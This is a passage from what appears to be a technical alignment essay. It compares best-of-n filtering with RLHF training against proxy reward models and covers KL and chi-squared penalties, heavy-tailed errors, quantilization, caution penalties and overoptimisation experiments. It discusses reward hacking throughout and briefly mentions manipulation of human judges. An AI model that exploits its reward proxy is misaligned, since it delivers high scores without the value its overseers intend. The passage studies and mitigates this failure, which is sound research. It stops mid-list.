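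Another solution is to sample from the tilted distribution instead of training towards it. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(U/λ), where λ plays the role of β. As n grows, the outputs approach the tilted distribution, with an error in KL divergence that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 1,000 samples and scores between 0 and 1, the paper's bound on the error is 0.04 nats at a λ of 0.2 but 5.5 nats at a λ of 0.1, so the bound is useful only for moderate selection. The method can't return an answer it has not drawn. With 100 samples, it returns Chan's outlier at most once in 10,000 outputs, whatever λ is.

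### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Ordinary best-of-n often comes close to the exponential tilt of the raw score but does not produce it exactly. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an effective β for each n under what it calls strong assumptions. For n = 1000 and scores with a standard deviation of 1, its formula gives β = 0.32, close to the 0.31 that matches the average score in the normal example. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, also under simplifying assumptions, that the two distributions become equivalent for very long outputs if the number of samples grows exponentially with length.

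There is an exact correspondence if one changes the reward. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, start from the density ratio of best-of-n. For continuous scores, with F(u) again the fraction of base answers that score u or less, it is

n·F(u)ⁿ⁻¹ = n·exp((n − 1)·log F(u)).

This is an exponential tilt with log F(u) in place of the score and β = 1/(n − 1), so best-of-1000 is the exact optimum of KL-regularised training with log F(u) as the reward and β = 1/999.

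The new reward depends only on an answer's rank. The best answer gets 0, a median answer gets −0.69, and an answer that beats only 1% of the others gets −4.6, so the reward mostly penalises bad answers. In Chan's example, the outlier gets 0 and an ordinary sentence scoring 99 gets −0.01. Amini, Vieira and colleagues independently derive a similar objective in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) and suggest that using ranks makes it less sensitive to outliers. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that it is also more robust to reward hacking. Chan's example supports this for rare, large errors. Ranking can't help if the reward model regularly scores bad answers highest, because they will still rank first.

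A developer can train a model towards this distribution and then generate a single answer per prompt, instead of n. There are two simple ways to do it:

- Fine-tune the model on the winners of best-of-n. This minimises the divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the model, and tends to make the model cover everything that best-of-n might return, at the price of also producing some poor answers.
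- Use reinforcement learning with log F(u) as the reward. This minimises the divergence in the other direction, and tends to concentrate the model on a few kinds of answer that best-of-n returns often.

Sessa and colleagues combined the two divergences with equal weight. They tested this on summarising news articles with n = 8, estimating each answer's rank from 16 samples of the base model. The combined method reduced both divergences, while fine-tuning on winners alone reached a lower reward. For larger models, they repeatedly imitated best-of-2, using a slowly updated copy of the trained model as the new base. Google used this version to train several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1.

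Gui and colleagues found that fine-tuning only on the best of n answers barely improved on the base model. Their method also trains on the worst answer and sets a target for how much more the model should favour the best answer over the worst. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with n = 8, models trained this way beat the base model more often than models trained with other methods did for a similar change in length.

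They also prove that best-of-n is close to the best possible trade-off between divergence and the chance of beating a random base answer. Best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1), and no method with the same divergence does better by more than one percentage point. However, the proof assumes that the answer with the higher score is actually better. It shows that best-of-n raises the proxy efficiently, but it does not cover cases where the proxy is wrong.

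How well a trained model copies the filter has to be measured. Amini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. In each of two comparisons of four training methods, theirs produced half of the points with the best trade-offs between performance and divergence. Best-of-n sampling itself did better than all four. The trained copy therefore loses something, but we can't tell from these measurements of reward and divergence whether it also loses some of the V that the filter would have delivered at the same score.

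### Penalties other than KL

Shlegeris wanted an argument that did not depend on the KL penalty, and a more general one is available. Let w(y) = p(y)/π(y) be the density ratio. Many penalties have the form λ·E_π[f(w)], where f is a strictly convex function, meaning that each further increase in w costs more than the last. The objective is then the base average of

w(y)·U(y) − λ·f(w(y)),

subject to the condition that w averages 1. The best w for each answer depends on that answer's score and on constants shared by all answers. Two answers with the same score therefore get the same w, so V at a given score is the same as in the base model. KL divergence is the case f(w) = w·log w. Any other penalty of this form prevents causal failure at the optimum just as well, and the choice between them affects only how the trained model distributes its outputs across scores.

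In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) recommend the chi-squared divergence, which is 1 less than the average of w² over the base distribution. It penalises large ratios much more heavily than KL does. At the optimum, w is 0 for answers below some cut-off score and rises linearly above it, whereas with KL it rises exponentially. The table shows the effect in Chan's example. It gives the share of outputs that are the outlier when each method selects hard enough to raise the ordinary sentences to a given average score.

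| Method | Ordinary average of 67 | Ordinary average of 99.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold filter | 0.00015% | 0.01% |
| Best-of-n | 0.0002% (n = 2) | 0.02% (n = 200) |
| Chi-squared penalty | 0.2% | 90% |
| KL penalty | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The chi-squared penalty allows moderate selection where the KL penalty allows none, but it also fails under strong selection. Both filters remain far safer because their results don't depend on how large the outlier's score is.

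Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee that does not require training to reach the optimum. Suppose U and V have a correlation of r in the base distribution. Let ΔU and ΔV be the changes in their averages, each in base standard deviations, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence. Then, for any trained model that gives zero probability to whatever the base model never does,

ΔV ≥ (1/r)·(ΔU − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

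If the right-hand side is positive, V has improved, however the model achieved its score. When the correlation is 0.6 and w has its ideal straight-line form, V is guaranteed to gain at least a third as much as U. Raising only the tone in the three-route example increases χ² so much that the right-hand side is negative, as it must be when V does not improve.

The guarantee applies to filters too, but it quickly becomes too weak to use. With normal scores and a correlation of 0.6, it guarantees an improvement for best-of-n only up to n = 7, though V keeps rising with n. The guarantee is this weak because it must hold for every joint distribution with that correlation, including ones where the highest scores are worthless.

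In experiments with language models, using a penalty mattered more than which penalty was used. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The base model scored 16.37 on the larger model, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With each penalty at its best setting, training with KL gave 16.81 and training with chi-squared gave 16.94. The KL results varied by about 0.27 between runs, so chi-squared's advantage is uncertain.

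The penalty mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy put more weight on the cost of insulin than the true reward did. Penalising differences from the original treatment policy in each individual decision let the model give slightly less insulin each time, which over many steps took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried penalising differences in occupancy measure, which is how often the model reaches each situation and takes each action there. With the KL penalty on individual decisions, the true reward was −73.4 thousand, slightly worse than the original policy's −72.6 thousand. With the chi-squared penalty on occupancy measure, it improved to −47.6 thousand. The two ways of measuring divergence are equivalent when a chatbot writes a single answer, but they can differ when a model acts over many turns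 or uses tools.

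## How filtering fails when selection is strong

Filtering keeps the base distribution's average V at each score, so strong selection does harm if that average falls at the highest scores. It can fall there because the range of possible outputs is limited, because a few bad outputs get top scores, or because the proxy's errors have heavy tails.

### A boundary on possible outputs

Garrabrant's example in *Goodhart Taxonomy* takes two correlated normal variables, U and V, and keeps only the points inside a large circle. He gives no numbers, so the table assumes a correlation of 0.8 and a radius of 5. It shows how rare each score U is and the average V at that score, with and without the circle.

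| Score | Average V without the circle | Average V with the circle | Draws needed, on average, to exceed the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.40 | 2.39 | 800 |
| 3.5 | 2.80 | 2.68 | 6,400 |
| 4.0 | 3.20 | 2.59 | 180,000 |
| 4.5 | 3.60 | 1.98 | 130 million |
| 4.8 | 3.84 | 1.27 | 400 billion |

At a score of 4.8, the boundary almost entirely determines V. Filtering on a proxy with a correlation of 0.3 would end at the same point, where U is 5 and V is 0.

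Under best-of-n, average V peaks at about 2.67 when n is around 10,000, then falls slowly. A filter of ordinary strength would never reach this peak. The best of a million draws has an average V of 2.39, roughly what the best of 500 would give.

With a tighter boundary, average V starts to fall at a much lower score. A circle of radius 3 excludes about 3% of the original distribution, but average V then peaks at a score of 2.1, which one draw in 130 exceeds. By a score of 2.8, which one draw in 90,000 exceeds, it has fallen from 1.45 to 0.85. A developer who looked only at ordinary outputs would see nearly the same correlation with either circle.

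Garrabrant uses the circle to separate extremal failure from regressional error. Without the circle, the extremal failure disappears and V keeps rising with U, but the regressional error remains because the winner's score still overstates its value.

### Rare outputs with top scores

Suppose one answer in a million contains a flaw that earns it the highest possible score. Best-of-n returns such an answer whenever one is among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. For the last column of the table, the other answers follow the normal model with a correlation of 0.6, and the flawed answer has a V of −10, ten standard deviations below average.

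| n | Chance of returning a flawed answer | Average V if no answers were flawed | Average V with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.94 | 1.93 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 2.31 | 2.19 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 2.63 | 1.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 2.92 | −5.2 |

Average V peaks when n is about 12,000. If the flawed answer were a hundred times worse, with a V of −1,000, the peak would come at about 200. The best n therefore depends on how bad the worst high-scoring answer is, and ordinary samples give no information about that. A developer who tested 10,000 unfiltered answers would have a 99% chance of seeing none with the flaw.

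A flaw in a reward model threatens a filter only if the base model sometimes writes text that exploits it, so the risk depends on the combined probability of all such texts. *Catastrophic Goodhart* searched for text that scores highly on Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. The best text it found scored 2.24, while ordinary answers from a Llama chat model averaged 0.33. But the Llama model would write that text only about once in 10⁵⁸² answers, so a filter would practically never return it. This kind of search can therefore find flaws in a reward model without showing that they threaten a filter.

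### Heavy-tailed errors

The third kind of failure can occur without a boundary or a special class of bad answers. Suppose the score is the true value plus an independent error, U = V + X. If a filter keeps outputs that score at least t, an output with value v passes when its error is at least t − v. The filter therefore multiplies the share of outputs with value v by a factor proportional to P(X ≥ t − v).

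How much this favours good outputs depends on the tail of X, which is how quickly the probability of large errors shrinks. Compare an output worth 1 with an output worth 0, for three kinds of error:

- If the error is normal with standard deviation 1, the better output is 43 times as likely to pass at a threshold of 4, and about 15,000 times as likely at a threshold of 10.
- If the error is exponential with mean 1, the better output is 2.7 times as likely to pass at either threshold.
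- If the error follows a power law, with P(X > x) proportional to x^(−2.5), the better output is 2.1 times as likely to pass at a threshold of 4, 1.3 times at 10 and 1.03 times at 100.

When errors follow a power law, a filter with a very high threshold barely separates good outputs from bad ones. Nearly every output that passes has an enormous error, and an error that large gets an output through almost regardless of its quality.

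*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses exponential and power-law errors for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, and normal errors for a normally distributed goal. The table uses the evenly spread goal, V, for all three proxies. Each proxy's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and each proxy has a correlation of 0.94 with the goal. Without filtering, V averages 0.5.

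| Share of outputs kept | Average V, normal error | Average V, exponential error | Average V, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

With mild selection, the three proxies perform almost equally well, though the one with power-law errors does slightly better than the others. Its performance peaks when the filter keeps about 8% of outputs, and stricter filtering loses nearly all of that gain.

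El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors follow a power law, keeping a smaller share of outputs than √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the correlation, can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, this threshold is nearly half of all outputs, and safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is only a rough guide, since it gives 35% for the proxies in the table.

When errors follow a power law, the goal and the score also become negatively correlated among outputs that pass a high threshold. A bad output needs a larger error to pass than a good one does, and an error that must be at least x exceeds x by an amount proportional to x on average. Worse outputs therefore tend to overshoot the threshold by more and get higher scores.

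*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a general version. As the threshold rises without limit, average V returns to its base value if X and V are independent and three conditions hold:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is extremely large, almost always just one of them is responsible. Log-normal and power-law errors both qualify.
- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. Formally, tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to 0 for some p above 1.

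The paper also proves a converse, that average V grows without limit if V has a finite mean but no upper limit and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to 0, as it does for normal errors. Heavy-tailed errors do no lasting harm if the goal has an even heavier tail, because an extreme score is then nearly always due to an extreme V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that in this case, for power laws, the correlation between score and V among the top outputs approaches 1.

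### What a rise and fall in V can reveal

In the power-law example, V rises and then falls even though the error has the same distribution for every output. There is no boundary past which the proxy works differently. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the post that grew into *Catastrophic Goodhart*, therefore classes this as regressional failure, the kind Garrabrant called the most benign. He advised choosing the option with the highest score, which is wrong when errors are heavy-tailed.

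So V rising and then falling as n grows doesn't prove that a filter has reached unfamiliar outputs where the proxy fails. But independent errors can't push average V below its base value, because a better output is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. If filtered outputs are worse on average than unfiltered ones, the errors must depend on the goal.

Yu and colleagues found that accuracy on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, peaked at 17.3% under best-of-n and fell to 1.7% at n = 512. Independent errors could explain this only if the base model's accuracy without filtering was 1.7% or less.

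*Catastrophic Goodhart* also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. The Starling model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for what a language model writes. The paper takes the results as a strong indication that the errors have light tails too, though 16,000 answers are too few to show much about scores that occur once in a million.

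If the errors were light-tailed and independent, stronger selection would never reduce V, but in other experiments it does. The paper's preferred explanation is that the errors are not independent. Its other possible explanations are that the search missed heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models have them and open ones don't.

One review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* had already objected to the independence assumption, using the example of an expert judging a proposal for making AI safe. The expert's judgement is normally informative, but if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, the judgement stops tracking quality, in a way that does not resemble random noise. Replying to a different objection, one of the post's authors said that they had set out to study regressional failure, which led naturally to assuming independence, and that extremal failure is probably more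 important overall.

### Errors that depend on the goal

When errors depend on the goal, V can fall below its base value even if the proxy looks unbiased. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of V, but its tail gets heavier as V gets lower. Very large errors then come mostly from very bad outputs, so average V falls without limit as the filter keeps a smaller and smaller share. A developer who checked the error's average and variance at every value of V would not detect the problem.

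They also simulate a recommendation system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has already shown, an effect the proxy underestimates. They drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm at random and picked the one with the highest proxy score, which is best-of-100,000 selection applied to algorithms instead of answers. The proxy and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the selected version had a true score of 986, while the highest true score among all the versions was 56,539. They caution that a simulation this simple is not compelling evidence about real systems.

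Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, ask how much dependence matters in general. If V and X are jointly normal, it changes little. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X, and c their covariance. When the filter keeps scores above a high threshold m, V averages about

m·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

This keeps rising with m as long as V has a larger variance than X, whatever their covariance. They call this case benign because V still improves, even though the correlation among the outputs that pass shrinks towards zero.

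In their heavy-tailed case, V is never negative and averages 1, and it tends to be low when the error is large. Above a high threshold m, V averages about (η/m)^(b − 1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b now means a lighter tail. As m rises, this average approaches 0, the lowest value V can take. With η = 1 and b = 3, V averages about 1/900 above a threshold of 30.

Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasise that V falls faster when the tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. This is true at a given threshold, but the share of outputs that pass is also about (η/m)^(b − 1), so for a given share kept, average V is in the limit the same whatever the tail. In best-of-n, n controls the share and not the threshold, so their result doesn't change how many samples a developer can safely draw.

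The two papers use "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it when goal and proxy become negatively correlated among the top outputs, while Majka and El-Mhamdi use it only when V falls to its minimum. The power-law column in the earlier table is strong by the first definition but only weak by the second.

Filtering can also fail when errors are smaller for good outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example in which V is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 if V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If every output had that normal error, average V would rise without limit as the threshold rose. In the example it levels off, because ordinary outputs with large errors reach high scores far more often than excellent outputs scored correctly. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because among the outputs with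 errors, those with V near 1 are by far the most likely to pass. The example still shows that making the proxy more accurate for the best outputs can reduce unlimited improvement to almost none.

### Whether this matters for answers that people judge

The discussion under Buck Shlegeris's post was partly about whether filtering has problems like these in practice. Erik Jenner doubted that, for the same score, training could destroy the useful correlations while filtering preserved them. He wrote that sufficiently strong filtering destroys correlations too, and linked to an example. He wondered whether filtering only seems safer because people almost never filter hard enough to please raters as much as a fine-tuned model would.

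Dalrymple replied with his conjecture that some answers are both as useful and as highly approved as possible. Jenner agreed that causal failure makes RLHF worse than filtering, but the conjecture did not persuade him. Raters may prefer simple answers because they feel more confident judging them, and the simplest answer that looks good may tend to be false. The most approved answers would then be bad, even if people could be convinced of the truth. Both methods would fail badly, and it would matter little that RLHF was worse, because a developer would have to solve the underlying problem anyway.

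The heavy-tail results support Jenner, because V falls without the kind of boundary that Dalrymple thought necessary. In the power-law example, excellent answers exist at every score, but at high scores they are no more common than in the base distribution.

Jenner thought the key question was how much selection people need. He agreed with Dalrymple about cases where they don't need the single most compelling answer. The examples above support this, since all of them are harmless at low n, but they also show that "low" can mean from about ten samples to ten thousand.

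Shlegeris asked whether extremal failure affects training and filtering equally, and Dalrymple thought it did. Rohin Shah expected it to be worse for filtering, since training can change how the model produces outputs. In the example of the flawed answer that occurs once in a million, a filter that reaches an average score near 4.9 needs a million samples and usually returns that answer. A model trained to be more accurate might reach the same score with typical outputs and write the flawed answer no more often than before.

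But this advantage depends on how training raises the score. At the optimum under a KL penalty, training reweights the base model's outputs by score, as a filter does, so it favours the same flawed answers. Training can avoid them only by changing how score relates to value, and training that can improve this relation can also make it worse.

### Limiting how hard the filter selects

To avoid extremal failure, Garrabrant suggests choosing an option with a high proxy score, but not one so high that the option comes from a domain very different from the one where the proxy was learned. One method he names is quantilization, which means choosing at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution.

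One safety condition for selection is that, for every possible cost, the average cost after selection is at most t times its average in the base distribution. Lawrence Chan pointed out in the same discussion that Jessica Taylor had proved a quantilizer with q = 1/t has the highest average score of any method that meets this condition.

The condition must hold for every possible cost, including one that falls on a single output, so no output can become more than t times as likely. Any method that stays within this limit also meets the condition for every cost. The highest average score then comes from making the top-scoring outputs t times as likely until their probabilities add up to 1, which happens once they cover the top 1/t.

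To choose q, a developer has to decide how much harm to guard against. In the example with one flawed answer in a million, a V of −10 for that answer makes the average harm under the base distribution 0.00001. Keeping the top 1 in 10,000 limits the average harm to 0.1 standard deviations. If the flaw were a hundred times worse, the same limit would require keeping the top 1%. The developer needs an estimate of this average harm under the base distribution, but doesn't need to know which outputs are flawed.

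A quantilizer is no better than best-of-n at detecting flawed answers. If it keeps the top thousandth, it returns the flaw once in 1,000 outputs, as best-of-1000 does. It is safer only if the developer sets it to keep a larger fraction, q.

A second proxy can help decide where to stop. Garrabrant suggests selecting with one proxy and using another, with independent errors, to estimate the true value of what was selected. As n increases, the second proxy would show where V starts to fall. The errors have to be independent in the extreme cases too, which may not be true of two reward models trained on the same judgements.

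Changing the scale of the scores does less for a filter than for training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that developers can sometimes transform or clip a heavy-tailed reward to give it light tails. But best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so taking their logarithm doesn't change which output it picks. Clipping does affect the choice, because it creates ties at the cap. If the filter breaks ties at random, it becomes equivalent to a threshold filter set at the cap when n is large. Clipping then limits selection in the same way as a quantilizer, and the developer again has to choose the cut-off. The paper also warns that if true value has a heavy tail, as profits from trading do, clipping makes a system ignore the largest gains and losses.

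*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* offers more gradual control through the weights exp(U/λ), where a larger λ means weaker selection. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a λ of at least 1/log(1 + 4nε) keeps the divergence from the exponential tilt below ε. The paper also proves that the method's average score falls short of the tilt's by a fraction that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. These guarantees cover the score and the divergence but not V.

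For a given average score, soft selection can be riskier than ordinary best-of-n. Suppose ordinary scores are normal with standard deviation 1, and the flawed answer, again one in a million, scores 4. Soft best-of-1000 with a λ of 0.5 has an average score of about 1.9 and returns the flawed answer about once in 3,400 outputs. Ordinary best-of-22 has the same average score but returns the flawed answer only about once in 45,000 outputs. Drawing more answers and choosing loosely among them gives the flawed answer more chances to appear.

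### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

Instead of selecting less, a developer can correct the scores. Yu and colleagues do this with a method they call caution, which lowers the score of answers unlike those the base model usually writes:

1. They take the reward model's internal representation of an answer, a list of numbers that it computes on the way to a score.
2. They train a second, smaller network to predict this representation, using ordinary answers from the base model.
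3. For each new answer, they measure the prediction error α, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar answers.
4. They choose the answer with the highest U − λα, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

This requires no new human judgements, and computing α takes about as much computation as computing the score. The table gives accuracy at the best n and at n = 512 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained the second network only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, so the other two benchmarks test how well it transfers.

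| Answers chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward model with the penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty improved results on all three benchmarks and nearly removed the decline on GSM8K. The reward model's score added some information on GSM8K, though the best setting there still gave most of the weight to the penalty. On the other two benchmarks, the score was so unreliable that the best results came from ignoring it and choosing the most familiar answer. These results show that unfamiliar answers with high scores were often wrong, but they are weaker evidence that the penalty can keep a useful reward model reliable under strong selection.

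The penalty's effect also depended on what the second network was trained to predict. Yu and colleagues' method, which trains it to predict the reward model's representation, reached 81.0% accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512, but accuracy was at most 74.9% when they trained it to predict the output of a random network instead.

They also prove that caution beats best-of-n by a margin that grows at least as fast as √(log n). The proof assumes that true value is a linear function of the answer's features, along with other conditions that they acknowledge are strong.

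Yu and colleagues contrast caution with a method by Huang and colleagues (2025), which keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the base distribution. They credit that method with strong guarantees, including that drawing more samples does not make the results worse. But they object that it treats all unusual answers alike and so rejects some that are unusually good. A milder version of this objection applies to caution, since a correct answer that uses an unfamiliar approach may also have a large prediction error.

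A filter that uses caution still filters, but its proxy is U − λα instead of U. It leaves the average V at each value of this new proxy unchanged, and it can still fail if some bad answers look familiar and score highly. Raters' preference for simple but false answers could cause this failure, because the base model may often write such answers.

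## Experiments that run both methods against the same proxy

We can't tell from theory alone whether training or filtering loses more of the goal V at a given proxy score U, because the answer depends on the joint distribution of U and V and on how training changes the model. A direct test applies both methods to the same base model with the same proxy, and measures V separately. Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran such a test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), and most later work builds on it.

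### A reward model in place of people

Measuring V at many levels of selection would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues instead defined the goal with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences for InstructGPT. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained the proxies, smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

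The base model was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations of how to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues applied best-of-n and PPO to it with the same proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The PPO runs had no penalty on distance from the base model, except in one separate test. Gao and colleagues set the base model's average score to 0 and reported all scores relative to it.

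Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Ordinary regression to the mean therefore does not fully explain the problem with filtering.

### Where each curve peaks

Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base model:

- Best-of-n: V = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β·log d)

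The constants α and β are positive and take different values for the two methods. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so V peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). V returns to the base model's average at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, V would peak at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or an n of about 1,400, and the gain would disappear at 25 nats.

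For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β·log d, so V peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β·exp(α/β − 1). V returns to the base average at d = exp(α/β), where the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000. They then ran the filter up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably wrong near the start of training. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

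Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, so V fell more slowly. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A base model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers and gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

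### Equal divergence and equal score

Best-of-n looks far more efficient than reinforcement learning at a given KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needs many more nats to produce the same gain in V, and V starts to fall at a much higher divergence. The divergence of best-of-n grows roughly with log n. Each PPO step starts from the model the previous step produced, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

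Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, although it works well within one method. A model can move a long way from the base model without changing either score. Suppose the base model makes ten independent choices of wording in each answer, each with even odds, and none of them affects quality. A model that always makes the same ten choices has moved 6.9 nats, further than best-of-1000. A well-aimed change can also alter behaviour substantially while moving the model only a few nats.

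When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning still began with a larger gap between the two scores, so it needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same V, but it later peaked at a higher V.

One would expect the larger early gap if training raised features that only the proxy rewards, as in causal failure. The gap doesn't prove this, because the results are averages over many prompts, and training may select harder on some prompts than on others. The averages could then differ even if V at each score stayed the same on every prompt.

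The higher peak is evidence against the claim that filtering preserves more of the goal at every score. It fits Rohin Shah's expectation that filtering would have the worse extremal problems.

Participants in the discussion under Buck Shlegeris's post cited the similarity between the two methods at equal proxy scores, though the person who raised it doubted that one could infer much about the long term from such evidence. One reply was that the trained model has moved much further from the base model by the time it reaches the same score. That reply carries little weight on Gao and colleagues' account of KL divergence, under which the extra distance may be harmless.

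Gao and colleagues also tested penalties on KL divergence. In theory, the best model under such a penalty has the same V at each proxy score as a filter. In the experiment, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise V, so the gap between them widened. V depended only on how far the model had moved, and the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. This doesn't refute the theory, which describes a fully optimised model, and Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Still, the penalty looks less protective than its standing among practitioners suggests. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists it as the main tool against over-optimisation in practice.

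### Which kind of failure caused the decline

Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using Garrabrant's four kinds of failure. For regressional error, they assume that U is V plus independent noise, and that V and the noise are both normal. V then always rises with U on average, as in the earlier normal example. They show that this also holds approximately when the noise is bounded and very small. Since V fell in their experiments, either the noise had some other distribution, such as one with heavy tails, or another kind of failure was involved.

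They think extremal failure was mainly responsible, because optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They interpret β as reflecting extremal failure, and think regressional error explains why V rises more slowly than the proxy score from the start.

The fitted curve for best-of-n supports them if it still holds past d = α/β, where it predicts that V falls below the base model's average. Filtering can't lower V that far when the proxy's errors are independent of V, so the errors would have to depend on V.

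Gao and colleagues use "causal" differently from Garrabrant. In their example, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a proxy may learn to reward length, and selecting on the proxy then gives longer answers that are no better. But if informativeness makes answers longer, selecting longer answers does improve quality, and causal failure in Garrabrant's sense would come only from padding them. Their description fits a narrower case, in which the proxy already accounts for informativeness and gives extra credit for length, as when the scout compares shoe sizes among players of equal height.

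They say that causal failure would look much like regressional error in their experiments. Causal failure in their sense involves a feature the proxy has learned wrongly, which affects training and filtering alike. We can't tell from this how much of the failure that David Dalrymple attributed to training occurred. The larger early gap may be a sign of that failure, but the experiment wasn't designed to isolate it.

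They did not expect to see adversarial failure, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They caution that their curves may not hold for models that can.

### Several reward models instead of one

In 2023, Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models to test whether a group of reward models is harder to exploit than a single one. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, and combined their scores by using the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies. They ran the experiment both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

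With best-of-n, taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented any decline in V up to n = 12,500, the largest value tested. Taking the mean prevented a decline only when the labels were clean. With noisy labels, the final gold score was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model.

With PPO, taking the lowest score from several reward models or penalising disagreement among them reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating the decline required a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

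These results don't show that filtering is easier to protect. Best-of-n went only to 8.4 nats of KL divergence, while some PPO runs went beyond 150. KL divergence can't be used to compare the two methods, so it's unclear which one put more pressure on the proxies. A comparison at equal proxy scores would be more informative.

Best-of-n with a single reward model can fail much earlier. According to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), Dubois and colleagues found in 2023 that with 25% label noise, performance fell once n exceeded 16. Yu and colleagues consider ensembles too expensive for most organisations, which typically train only one reward model per domain.

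### What a gold model leaves out

A gold reward model gives researchers unlimited, consistent measurements of the goal, so they can trace a whole curve instead of a few points. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used this design with Gemma models and best-of-n up to n = 405. Of the three reward models compared, the standard one gave its chosen answers the highest proxy scores, but the gold model scored those answers lowest.

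But a gold model can be wrong too. Gao and colleagues list the answers that best-of-n chose for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a small proxy. From 10 samples it chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it chose an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000 it chose an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. One riddle is little evidence about averages, but it illustrates how an experiment can count a failure as a success.

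The gold model and the proxies may also make the same mistakes, since all are GPT-3 models and the proxies were trained on the gold model's choices. If both give a misleading answer a high score, the experiment doesn't detect the failure. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to real settings if reward models are substantially correlated.

Dalrymple raised a more basic objection. He distinguished three quantities:

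- the score from the learned reward model;
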